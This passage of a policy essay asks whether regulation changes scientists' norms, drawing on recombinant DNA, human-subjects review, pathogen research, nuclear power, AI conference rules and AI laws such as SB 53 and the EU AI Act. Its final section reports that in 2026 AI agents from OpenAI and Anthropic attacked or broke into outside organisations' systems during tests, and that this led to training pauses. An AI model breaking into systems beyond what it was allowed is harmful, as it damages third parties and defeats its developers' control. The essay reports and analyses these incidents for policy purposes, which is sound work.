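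Scientists remained divided, although along slightly different lines. The virologist Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function experiments, called much of the policy excellent in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected in its *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) that work done in line with earlier safety guidance now counted as dangerous. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies might apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

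Lipsitch and Gronvall had disagreed about how much oversight was necessary, but both were more favourable in 2024 than in 2026. The danger had not changed much in two years, so their reactions suggest that how a government writes a rule can affect whether scientists will defend it to each other. However, they are only two people, and journalists seek them out because they hold strong views.

Gronvall's fear of a chilling effect has some basis. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 because they might be dangerous, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied human antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. These details come from 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Researchers who see colleagues' projects suspended in this way learn that the government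 is worried, but not which experiments they should avoid.

The uncertainty continued into November 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either November 17 or mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, has entries up to November 16. It shows no such guidance from NIH and describes the suspended projects as still paused.

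The field had seen five policies, two funding suspensions and its own moratorium in 14 years. No survey compares what virologists expected of one another before and after any of these measures, but a shared norm seems unlikely because virologists publicly disagree about what they ought to do.

One explanation is that the rules never lasted long enough to change anyone's expectations. Causation may also have run the other way, with governments changing the rules repeatedly because scientists gave them conflicting advice and because the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory made the subject partisan. Both explanations are probably partly right. If scientists' disagreement was the main cause, a longer-lasting rule might have produced obedience but would not have created a norm.

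### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees writes that many electricity companies had been running reactors much as they ran coal-fired plants, and had assumed that meeting the government's rules made a plant safe enough. After the accident, they realised that a disaster at any plant could lead the public to demand the closure of all of them. Before the end of 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

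INPO inspects its own members. It sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other companies. The team watches how people work, checks equipment and records, and gives the plant's managers a confidential report and a grade. INPO tells the companies' chief executives how the plants compare at their annual meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face colleagues who know that he is endangering their business. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

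INPO can't close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. Rees argues that INPO's influence depends on this threat. His main example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were at fault, and the chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure had failed on its own, but it determined who lost their jobs once the government had stepped in.

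The industry's record improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which occur when a reactor's safety systems detect a problem, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The average radiation dose that each reactor's workforce received fell by more than half between 1980 and 1990.

INPO accounts for only part of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms in the same years, and operators gained experience. Every company joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare with the members. Careful operation was also profitable, because an unplanned shutdown loses revenue. American reactors went from producing 56% of their potential output in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Managers who cared only about profit would have wanted some of the same improvements.

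Still, this case offers the best evidence of colleagues punishing lapses. INPO's standards also go further than the law, and its inspectors judge habits that would be hard to specify in a written rule. But executives had reasons to comply apart from any norm, because a poor grade could raise their insurance premiums or attract the regulator's attention.

The norm also had gaps, even after two decades of peer inspection. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to contain the pressure. Managers had postponed proper cleaning and inspection of the lid to avoid interrupting production.

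### Did the law create the norm?

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Who moved first | What the government added | Best evidence of a norm | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists | Detailed guidelines, enforced through grants | Everyone observed a voluntary moratorium | It came before the rule and lasted only months |
| Human subjects | A funding agency and a few critics | Compulsory review before a study begins | Journals and colleagues expect review | The law has never lapsed, and attitudes were changing anyway |
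| Dangerous pathogens | Leading flu researchers, who then resumed | Five policies and two funding suspensions | Both camps welcomed the 2024 policy | It never took effect, and the camps remain divided |
| Nuclear power | The industry, after an accident | A regulator that could close plants | Executives put pressure on careless colleagues | Care was also profitable, and the regulator was watching |

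Every field here that a legislature acted on had already shown some concern of its own. The clearest successes, recombinant DNA and nuclear power, began with leading members who wanted more care and had the standing to ask for it. The government then made the standard binding on people who had not helped set it, or frightened them into cooperating. This helped, since a voluntary moratorium that lasts seven months may not last seven years, and Peach Bottom's managers ignored their peers until the NRC closed the plant. But enforcing a standard that leading members already support is a smaller achievement than moving a whole field from a lax norm to a careful one.

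The human-subjects case is the best counterexample. Beecher and the Public Health Service had called for more care, but neither had persuaded the profession to accept routine outside review. Congress made it mandatory, and within a generation it was ordinary. A government can apparently spread a norm that only a minority holds if it makes the practice compulsory for long enough and newcomers learn it as part of the job.

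In pathogen research, respected scientists disagree about whether some experiments should be done at all, although everyone in the field accepts that laboratories should be safe. Forbidding those experiments means taking one side in that disagreement.

AI researchers agree far more about safety research than about the pace of progress. So a rule requiring tests before release would resemble the 1976 guidelines, at least if leading companies already run such tests. A limit on training large models would be more like the ban on dangerous pathogen research. It might still be justified, but researchers would be unlikely to enforce it on each other soon.

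### How AI differs

AI companies face more commercial pressure than most people in these cases did. Biologists who followed the 1974 moratorium risked losing a discovery to a rival, but their field had almost no industry yet. Genentech, the first important company to use recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they could teach each other how to run reactors without losing customers. An AI company that shares its safety methods may help a direct competitor release a product sooner.

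Drug companies are a better comparison, since they also compete for large profits. They submit to ethics review partly because American regulators won't accept data from trials that lack it, and a drug can't be sold without approval. Licensing would give a government similar power over AI companies. Conditions on research grants were much of the reason regulation worked in the three scientific cases, but they wouldn't give a government that power, because the companies that train the largest AI models mainly use private money.

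The number of actors is more encouraging, because only a few companies train the largest models. That should make it easier for them to watch each other, as the nuclear companies do. LaCroix and Mohseni's model also suggests that small groups sustain a norm more easily. But small numbers are not enough. The virologist Michael Imperiale estimates, according to Undark, that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the most worrying pathogen research, and their field has the least agreement of the four. The leading AI developers are also not all in the same country. INPO's members all answered to the same regulator, and all would have suffered if Congress had turned against nuclear power. By contrast, Chinese AI companies might welcome an American law that punished their American rivals.

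An accident or scandal played a large part in two of the cases. Everyone could see that something had gone badly wrong at Three Mile Island, and nobody could defend Tuskegee once the facts were public. COVID-19 killed far more people than either, but scientists never agreed on whether it came from a laboratory, and the dispute made them trust each other less. The effect of such an event seems to depend on whether people in the field agree about its cause. The cause of an AI accident could be clear or disputed. If a model sabotaged a hospital's computers during a test, its developer could hardly deny responsibility. If criminals used a model to plan an attack, the developer might argue that the criminals could have planned it without the model, and other companies might see no reason to change.

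The recombinant DNA case shows that a field can act before any accident. However, Berg and his colleagues asked for a short pause in a technique that few laboratories had mastered. A pause in AI would delay companies that have products, investors and thousands of staff.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these episodes because they were dramatic, and dramatic episodes may be a poor guide to what regulation usually does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments regulated 20 fields and the rules changed the norm in five. Historians write about all five successes but only the three most dramatic of the 15 failures. Someone who reads about those eight cases will find that regulation worked in 63% of them, when the rate across all 20 is 25%.

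People also tend to write about cases with strong central characters. Berg and Beecher are likely to get a larger role in a history than the officials who drafted the rules or the researchers who quietly complied. A law that changed a field without any respected insider speaking up would make less of a story. Insiders moved first in all four cases, but this may partly reflect which cases people write about. That bias makes regulation look less effective, whereas the neglect of failures makes it look more effective.

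The good reputation of the Asilomar guidelines is also partly luck, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than the conference's organisers had feared. If a modified bacterium had caused an epidemic in 1978, the same guidelines might now be a standard example of scientists regulating themselves too lightly.

One remedy is to choose cases by a change in the law, before looking at what happened next. The studies of motorcycle helmets and compulsory voting did this, and both found that compliance fell after governments dropped the requirement. AI researchers might keep a norm that riders and voters would drop, because researchers belong to a profession whose members review each other's work and decide whom to hire. To find out, someone would have to list the rules that governments have imposed on scientists and engineers, including the forgotten ones, and check how members of those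 professions acted after each rule changed.

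## What AI rules since 2023 have done to researchers' conduct

Nobody has surveyed AI researchers before and after a law in the way described earlier, so we have to infer the effects of AI rules from what researchers and companies have published. The clearest record comes from rules the field imposed on itself. A conference rule works like a small regulation because everyone who submits a paper faces it, most people want to publish badly enough to comply, and the papers show what they did.

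### A rule about sharing code

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began a programme to make published results easier to reproduce. Authors had to fill in a checklist about their experiments. The organisers also said they expected, but did not require, code to be released for accepted papers with a new algorithm. Sharing code resembles following a safety norm in that it takes time and may expose embarrassing errors, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

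The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). The conference's organisers had not threatened to reject papers without code. Many authors from industry left code out of their first submission but added it after their paper was accepted.

Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that the share at NeurIPS had been growing since 2016, when it was 27.6%, although it grew fastest between 2018 and 2019. Through 2021, the share exceeded 5% only once at a leading robotics conference and had only just passed 2% at a leading control theory conference, neither of which explicitly encouraged authors to share code. But robotics code often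 works only on one laboratory's hardware, and control theory is more mathematical, so these fields are a poor guide to what NeurIPS authors would have done without the programme. A better comparison is ICML, another large machine learning conference, which "highly encouraged" code in 2019 and reached 67%. The similar result suggests that the exact wording mattered less than a general shift in the field, which both conferences may have reinforced.

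The evidence that the checklist itself helped is weaker. Only 34% of reviewers found authors' answers useful for judging a paper, and Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of research. Authors' answers were not always reliable either. About 40% reported that they had supplied code at submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have missed the code. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that authors reported a link to code for 47.5% of accepted papers in language research, but the true figure might be 32.8% if they misreported as often as authors at NeurIPS.

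The change did not fully last. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined accepted papers at five leading conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, from 2021 to 2025. After several years of growth, code sharing fell at all five in 2025, to between 40% and 50% of papers. The decline had begun in 2023 at two of them. We can't compare these figures directly with the 74.4% of 2019, because the studies counted code differently, but the direction is clear. A shift towards theory doesn't explain the decline, since the share of papers on topics that call for experiments was rising.

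Authors shared less code while NeurIPS still had a policy encouraging them to share it, which is a worse sign for a norm than a decline after repeal. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they list the usual excuses: authors had no time to tidy the code, the person who wrote it had left, or a company wanted to keep it from competitors. If code has become more valuable commercially, researchers lose more by sharing it, and in the esteem model a large enough rise in that loss destroys the careful equilibrium.

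Researchers still gain some esteem from releasing code. Papers with code receive more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, although better papers may also be more likely to come with code. Hicsonmez and colleagues also know researchers who refuse to compare their results with any paper that lacks code. No conference asked them to do this, but it penalizes researchers who don't release code, since a paper that others ignore does little for its author's career.

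### A rule about discussing harm

The second experiment was more directly related to safety. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics experts.

The rule changed what authors wrote. In a sample of 100 machine learning papers from before the requirement, 98 did not mention any potential for harm (*Automating Ambiguity*, 2022). In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. Only 10% declared the exercise inapplicable or otherwise opted out. About 80% used the word "negative" or a synonym, but this measure is crude because it also counts statements that the work has no negative effects.

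Most statements were short, with an average of 169 words and a median of 138. They used words for good effects more often than words for bad ones. But a few authors did far more than the rule required. The paper that introduced GPT-3, the language model behind the first ChatGPT systems, had a 4,337-word statement on misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions.

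A survey of 50 researchers helps explain the brevity. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, found that a large majority of those who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75% believed it had played no part in the decision on their paper. The respondents were volunteers and too few to represent the conference, but their belief was reasonable, since the organisers had said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. One respondent wrote, "I expect these statements to become pro forma with time". In Bicchieri's terms, the respondents had a formal duty and little reason to think colleagues cared how they met it.

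NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Its 2021 checklist instead asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects, and any discussion had to fit within the page limit. The 2024 checklist still asked about effects, both positive and negative, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). Other conferences copied the idea. The computer vision conference CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022, as *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports. In 2024, a conference on fairness in computing encouraged authors to describe their work's possible adverse effects, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024).

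However, Edelman's employers also copied one another's complaint procedures, and the spread of a form doesn't show that anyone takes it seriously. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It analysed a later checklist, as completed for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing. When asked whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, 53% of authors did not answer yes. Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of these explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. In the main part of the conference, 281 of 1,809 checklists contradicted themselves, for example by denying that the study had used any data or software and then describing their documentation.

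Jinnath and Zhao may be too harsh in treating these answers as evidence of superficial compliance. A paper on grammar may have no risks worth discussing, and a four-word answer like "We release no data" is complete. But authors complied with the questions about reproducibility more often than those about ethics and social effects, the same contrast as between the two NeurIPS experiments. A researcher can expect citations and grateful colleagues for sharing code, but may get nothing for writing a thoughtful page about misuse.

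### What authors did after reviewers left

A conference can influence an author for only a few months. If it rejects her paper, she can send it elsewhere, and the new reviewers may never learn what the first reviewers objected to. Resubmission therefore gives us an unusually good view of conduct that the first reviewers can no longer punish.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 of them for ethical concerns, such as a failure to protect privacy or a risk of harmful use. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues identified later public versions of 446 of the rejected or withdrawn papers and compared each with the original, looking for changes that addressed the concern.

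| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a new passage on limitations | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the 76 papers improved substantially when authors removed identifying information, sought consent, restricted access to data or added safety tests, but 83% left the work itself unchanged. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

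These figures don't show that 83% of authors ignored a valid warning. In most of the histories, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may have been wrong. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag left no later version to find, and the researchers traced only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. On the other hand, some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The researchers invited 25 authors to interviews and only three agreed, so we know little about motives.

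Timing may explain part of the result. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that authors submit to a conference after finishing their research, whereas ethics boards and funders step in before it begins. An author who has already collected her data can add a paragraph in an hour, but collecting the data again might take a year. In 2020, researchers at Stanford tried stepping in before the research began by making a review of social effects a condition of some funding. Governments can also choose when their rules apply, and a rule that applies before training could change what a company builds, while one that applies at release will mostly change what the company does in the final weeks.

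### Compute thresholds

The first American rule on large models was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on a statute meant for national defence, a strong sign that the government was worried about more than faulty products.

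The order might have changed researchers' views of the danger, but it gave them little new evidence about what to expect of each other. Companies sent their reports to the government, not the public, so an engineer at one company could not use them to learn whether engineers elsewhere had tested their models carefully.

In December 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) warned that the order was in danger because AI safety advocates had failed to protect it from partisan conflict. President Trump revoked it the following month, on his first day in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

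After the order ended, companies kept testing models and publishing the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic continued to let a government institute examine their models under voluntary agreements. This is weak evidence that the order created or strengthened a norm that outlasted it. Companies had published such results before the order, so it could hardly have created the practice. It also had little time to strengthen the practice, and few models, if any, had crossed its threshold by the time it ended.

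Companies were also inconsistent about publishing safety reports. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later. In April, OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not at the frontier. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without one. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and the company published a report the next month. No American law required a report then, so fear of a penalty can't explain the criticism. Their criticism is one of the best signs of a safety norm among researchers at rival companies, although it is easier to criticise a competitor than one's own employer.

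The European Union has kept its threshold, which is a tenth of the former American one and so covers more models. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that the original 2021 proposal followed product safety law and focused on particular uses of AI. Legislators added requirements for generative AI after the release of ChatGPT.

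A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. The law alone was too vague for companies to coordinate on, and the code partly solves that problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because the signatures were public, each company's staff could see what several rivals had agreed to do. The signatures are weaker evidence of a norm, since the legal duties bind developers whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to show compliance.

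The duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. This gap created a useful natural experiment. If companies had complied fully in that year, and no better once fines were possible, that would be some evidence that they were not just avoiding fines, although they knew fines were coming and had good reason to prepare. Nobody has published a comparison of testing before and after the change, and any such comparison would now have to separate the effect of enforcement from that of the incidents of summer 2026.

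Leicht thought the Act had used up much political goodwill and was unpopular in the member states that matter most to AI. He may have been right about governments, but researchers don't necessarily share their governments' views. A French engineer might resent the Act as a burden on her country's companies, or welcome it as an excuse to test more.

### Licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework that September, but Congress did not adopt it.

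The proposal still sent a signal, since the head of a leading company was asking for limits on his own work. Researchers could conclude that Altman feared the technology, or that he wanted a barrier against smaller competitors. Leicht describes how critics accused safety advocates of serving the largest companies even for supporting testing requirements, which are much milder than a licence. A researcher who accepted that criticism would not take the proposal as evidence that the technology was dangerous.

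No country appears to require a licence to train a large model. China comes closest to requiring one for release. Hadfield notes that it has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots, and a company must complete a filing with regulators before it offers a chatbot to the public. But the system also serves the government's control of political speech, so a Chinese researcher whose chatbot fails to gain approval may learn more about what chatbots are forbidden to say than about catastrophic risk.

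Hadfield favours a registry for the most advanced models, which she proposed with two colleagues in 2023. Developers would have to disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a worker has permission to work. If one developer's disclosures revealed an unexpected danger, the government could suspend registrations and halt the use of similar models.

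Such a registry would give governments information they lack. Hadfield argues that much of the relevant knowledge is held by people whom AI companies have bound to secrecy. But the registry's disclosures would be confidential, a weakness it would share with Biden's order. To change what engineers expect of their rivals, the regulator would have to publish at least a summary of them.

### Disclosure and audit

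California's SB 1047 would have gone beyond disclosure by requiring developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers whose negligence led to a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

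The fight over the bill showed how divided the field was. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, although OpenAI opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it, while Yann LeCun, who had shared computer science's highest award with them for their work on neural networks, did not. An engineer who had thought that nobody in the industry wanted regulation would have learned that she was wrong, but also that some of the people she most admired opposed the bill.

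Leicht argues that the bill's defeat left advocates worse off. Smaller AI companies and academics who favour freely available models largely kept opposing the bill even after its sponsors made concessions, and they would find it easier to organise next time. He also thought that advocates had damaged their credibility by stressing the danger of AI-designed pathogens before the evidence supported it. If so, researchers can conclude from a failed bill that a warning was premature, and be slower to believe the next one.

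His prediction about laws was too pessimistic. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report what they learned about a new model's risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but does not take effect until January 2027, so it can have changed conduct only by leading developers to prepare for it. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar disclosure and audit measure.

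SB 53 fits the theory in three ways. Because the frameworks are public, an engineer can see what a rival has promised. The law's protection for employees makes it safer to report a colleague or manager, as Acemoglu and Jackson advise. The law also started close to what leading companies already did, so researchers had little reason to resent it.

That last advantage makes the law's effect hard to detect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so those that published or updated them under SB 53 were also keeping that promise. Whether engineers now follow the frameworks more closely when a launch is near would be better evidence of the law's effect, but we can't learn that from a published document.

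Disclosure could even make companies promise less. Suppose a company wants to announce that it will delay any model that fails a certain test, but isn't sure it could bear the delay. Without SB 53, it might make the promise and hope that no model fails. Under SB 53, breaking the promise could bring a fine, so its lawyers may prefer a vaguer promise. The law lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why, so the company can still weaken its promise, but must do so publicly.

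### Signals in the other direction

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, so researchers elsewhere probably learned more from its retreat than they would have from the same decision by another company. An engineer who wanted her own company to promise a pause could no longer point to Anthropic's promise. A company that is far ahead risks little by pausing, but when the race is close a pause may give a rival the lead, and that is when Anthropic would keep going. The new condition therefore suggests that Anthropic thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, though the condition could also fit Grace's mixed game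 if Anthropic would hold back alongside its rivals but doubts that they would join it.

There is no evidence that SB 53 caused the retreat, but the law did not prevent it. A disclosure law can require a company to follow its own standard while still allowing the company to weaken that standard.

The federal government has sent conflicting messages. President Trump repealed Biden's order and, in September 2026, publicly rejected limits on AI. At the end of that month, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. By the earlier argument about costly signals, researchers should infer little about the government's fears from an agreement that requires almost no sacrifice from it, particularly when the president opposes stronger measures.

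The accord may still affect what companies expect of one another. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each knows that the others have publicly accepted outside auditors. That could help if each wants to be audited but fears being the only one. But "internal controls" can mean a team with the power to stop a launch or a manual that nobody reads, and companies can't coordinate on a standard that vague.

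### The four tests

The evidence for each kind of rule looks like this when we set it against the four tests of a changed norm.

| Rule | Better conduct beyond its reach | More than it asks | Colleagues punish lapses | Survives repeal or lack of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sharing | Little in robotics or control theory | Yes, since sharing was voluntary | Some researchers ignore papers without code | Partly: sharing grew, then fell in 2025 |
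| Impact statements and ethics flags | 83% of traced papers kept the same methods | A few long, serious statements | Usually only one reviewer objects | The question survived, but often with superficial answers |
| Biden's executive order | Unclear, since few models were above the threshold | Companies also published results | Rivals' researchers criticised xAI | Testing continued, but it was older than the order |
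| EU AI Act | No measurement | Some companies signed a voluntary code | No clear case | No comparison across the year without fines |
| SB 53 | No measurement | Little sign so far | No clear case | Still in force |

The rules worked best for code sharing, which researchers already had the most reason to value. The impact statement required work that many of them thought speculative or outside their expertise, and they mostly responded by writing text rather than changing what they did. This fits the history of recombinant DNA better than that of research on human subjects. The rules helped when they backed a practice that was already gaining support, and no rule here turned a minority's practice into the whole field's.

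The evidence from conferences may understate what a government could do, though. NeurIPS could not fine anyone, and it dropped its impact statement requirement after a year. Congress kept ethics review for research on people in place long enough for a generation of researchers to train under it. University researchers' resistance to writing a paragraph about ethics is also weak evidence of how engineers would respond to regulation at a company whose model could break into a hospital's network.

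### Did the norm come before the law?

The most striking change in conduct came in the summer of 2026 and may owe little to any law. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking government to act. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents.

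Advocates of regulation could claim these events as a success. The companies had faced growing legal pressure for three years, the EU's power to impose fines began in August, and SB 53 required developers to report serious incidents. Perhaps staff had come to expect more care from one another and insisted on it when something went wrong.

The pauses are better explained as reactions to accidents. The two companies that paused were the ones whose models had broken into other people's systems, and they paused the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong. Neither the EU's rules nor California's required them to stop. A company whose product has just attacked another firm has other reasons to pause, including lawsuits, angry customers and fear that it will happen again. As the earlier comparison of false signs of a norm showed, a reaction to an accident can pass all four tests while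 people still remember the accident.

The letter is also hard to explain as a response to the law, because its signers asked for more law. It suggests that many employees already believed the industry should be more careful. About ten times as many people signed it as had joined the AI company employees' appeal for SB 1047 two years earlier, but the companies had hired many more people since then and the requests were different, so this doesn't mean that concern had grown tenfold. Still, the letter could change expectations. A worried engineer who had thought she was almost alone now knew of 1,100 others, and her managers knew that she was aware of them.

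The letter's signatories had a norm of care, yet they asked the government for help. This makes most sense if they had what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, the belief that others agreed with them, but lacked the empirical expectation that others would act. An engineer might be sure that her peers at a rival company wanted more testing, and equally sure that the rival's managers would skip it to launch first. Anthropic's new policy gave her a reason to expect managers to do this. A law could give each company reason to expect the others to be careful too.

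If that is right, asking whether the norm or the law came first is a little misleading. Researchers' concern can produce a law, and the law can then turn that concern into conduct, as NIH's guidelines did for the biologists who had called for them. Regulation would then be only part of the reason a field moves from a lax norm to a careful one. The law would have changed what researchers expected others to do, but they would have changed their own minds about what one ought to do, partly because of the accidents.

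A less hopeful reading fits the same facts. The signatories were a minority of a workforce whose size we don't know, and people who sign a letter after a frightening month may not delay a launch the following year. Executives decided on the pauses and could end them just as quickly. The two readings lead to different predictions for 2027, when memories of the attacks will have faded and the rules in California, New York and Europe will all be in force. If engineers then hold back a model because of a weakness that has not yet harmed anyone and no law mentions, fear of another incident like the one at Hugging Face will be a less convincing explanation.
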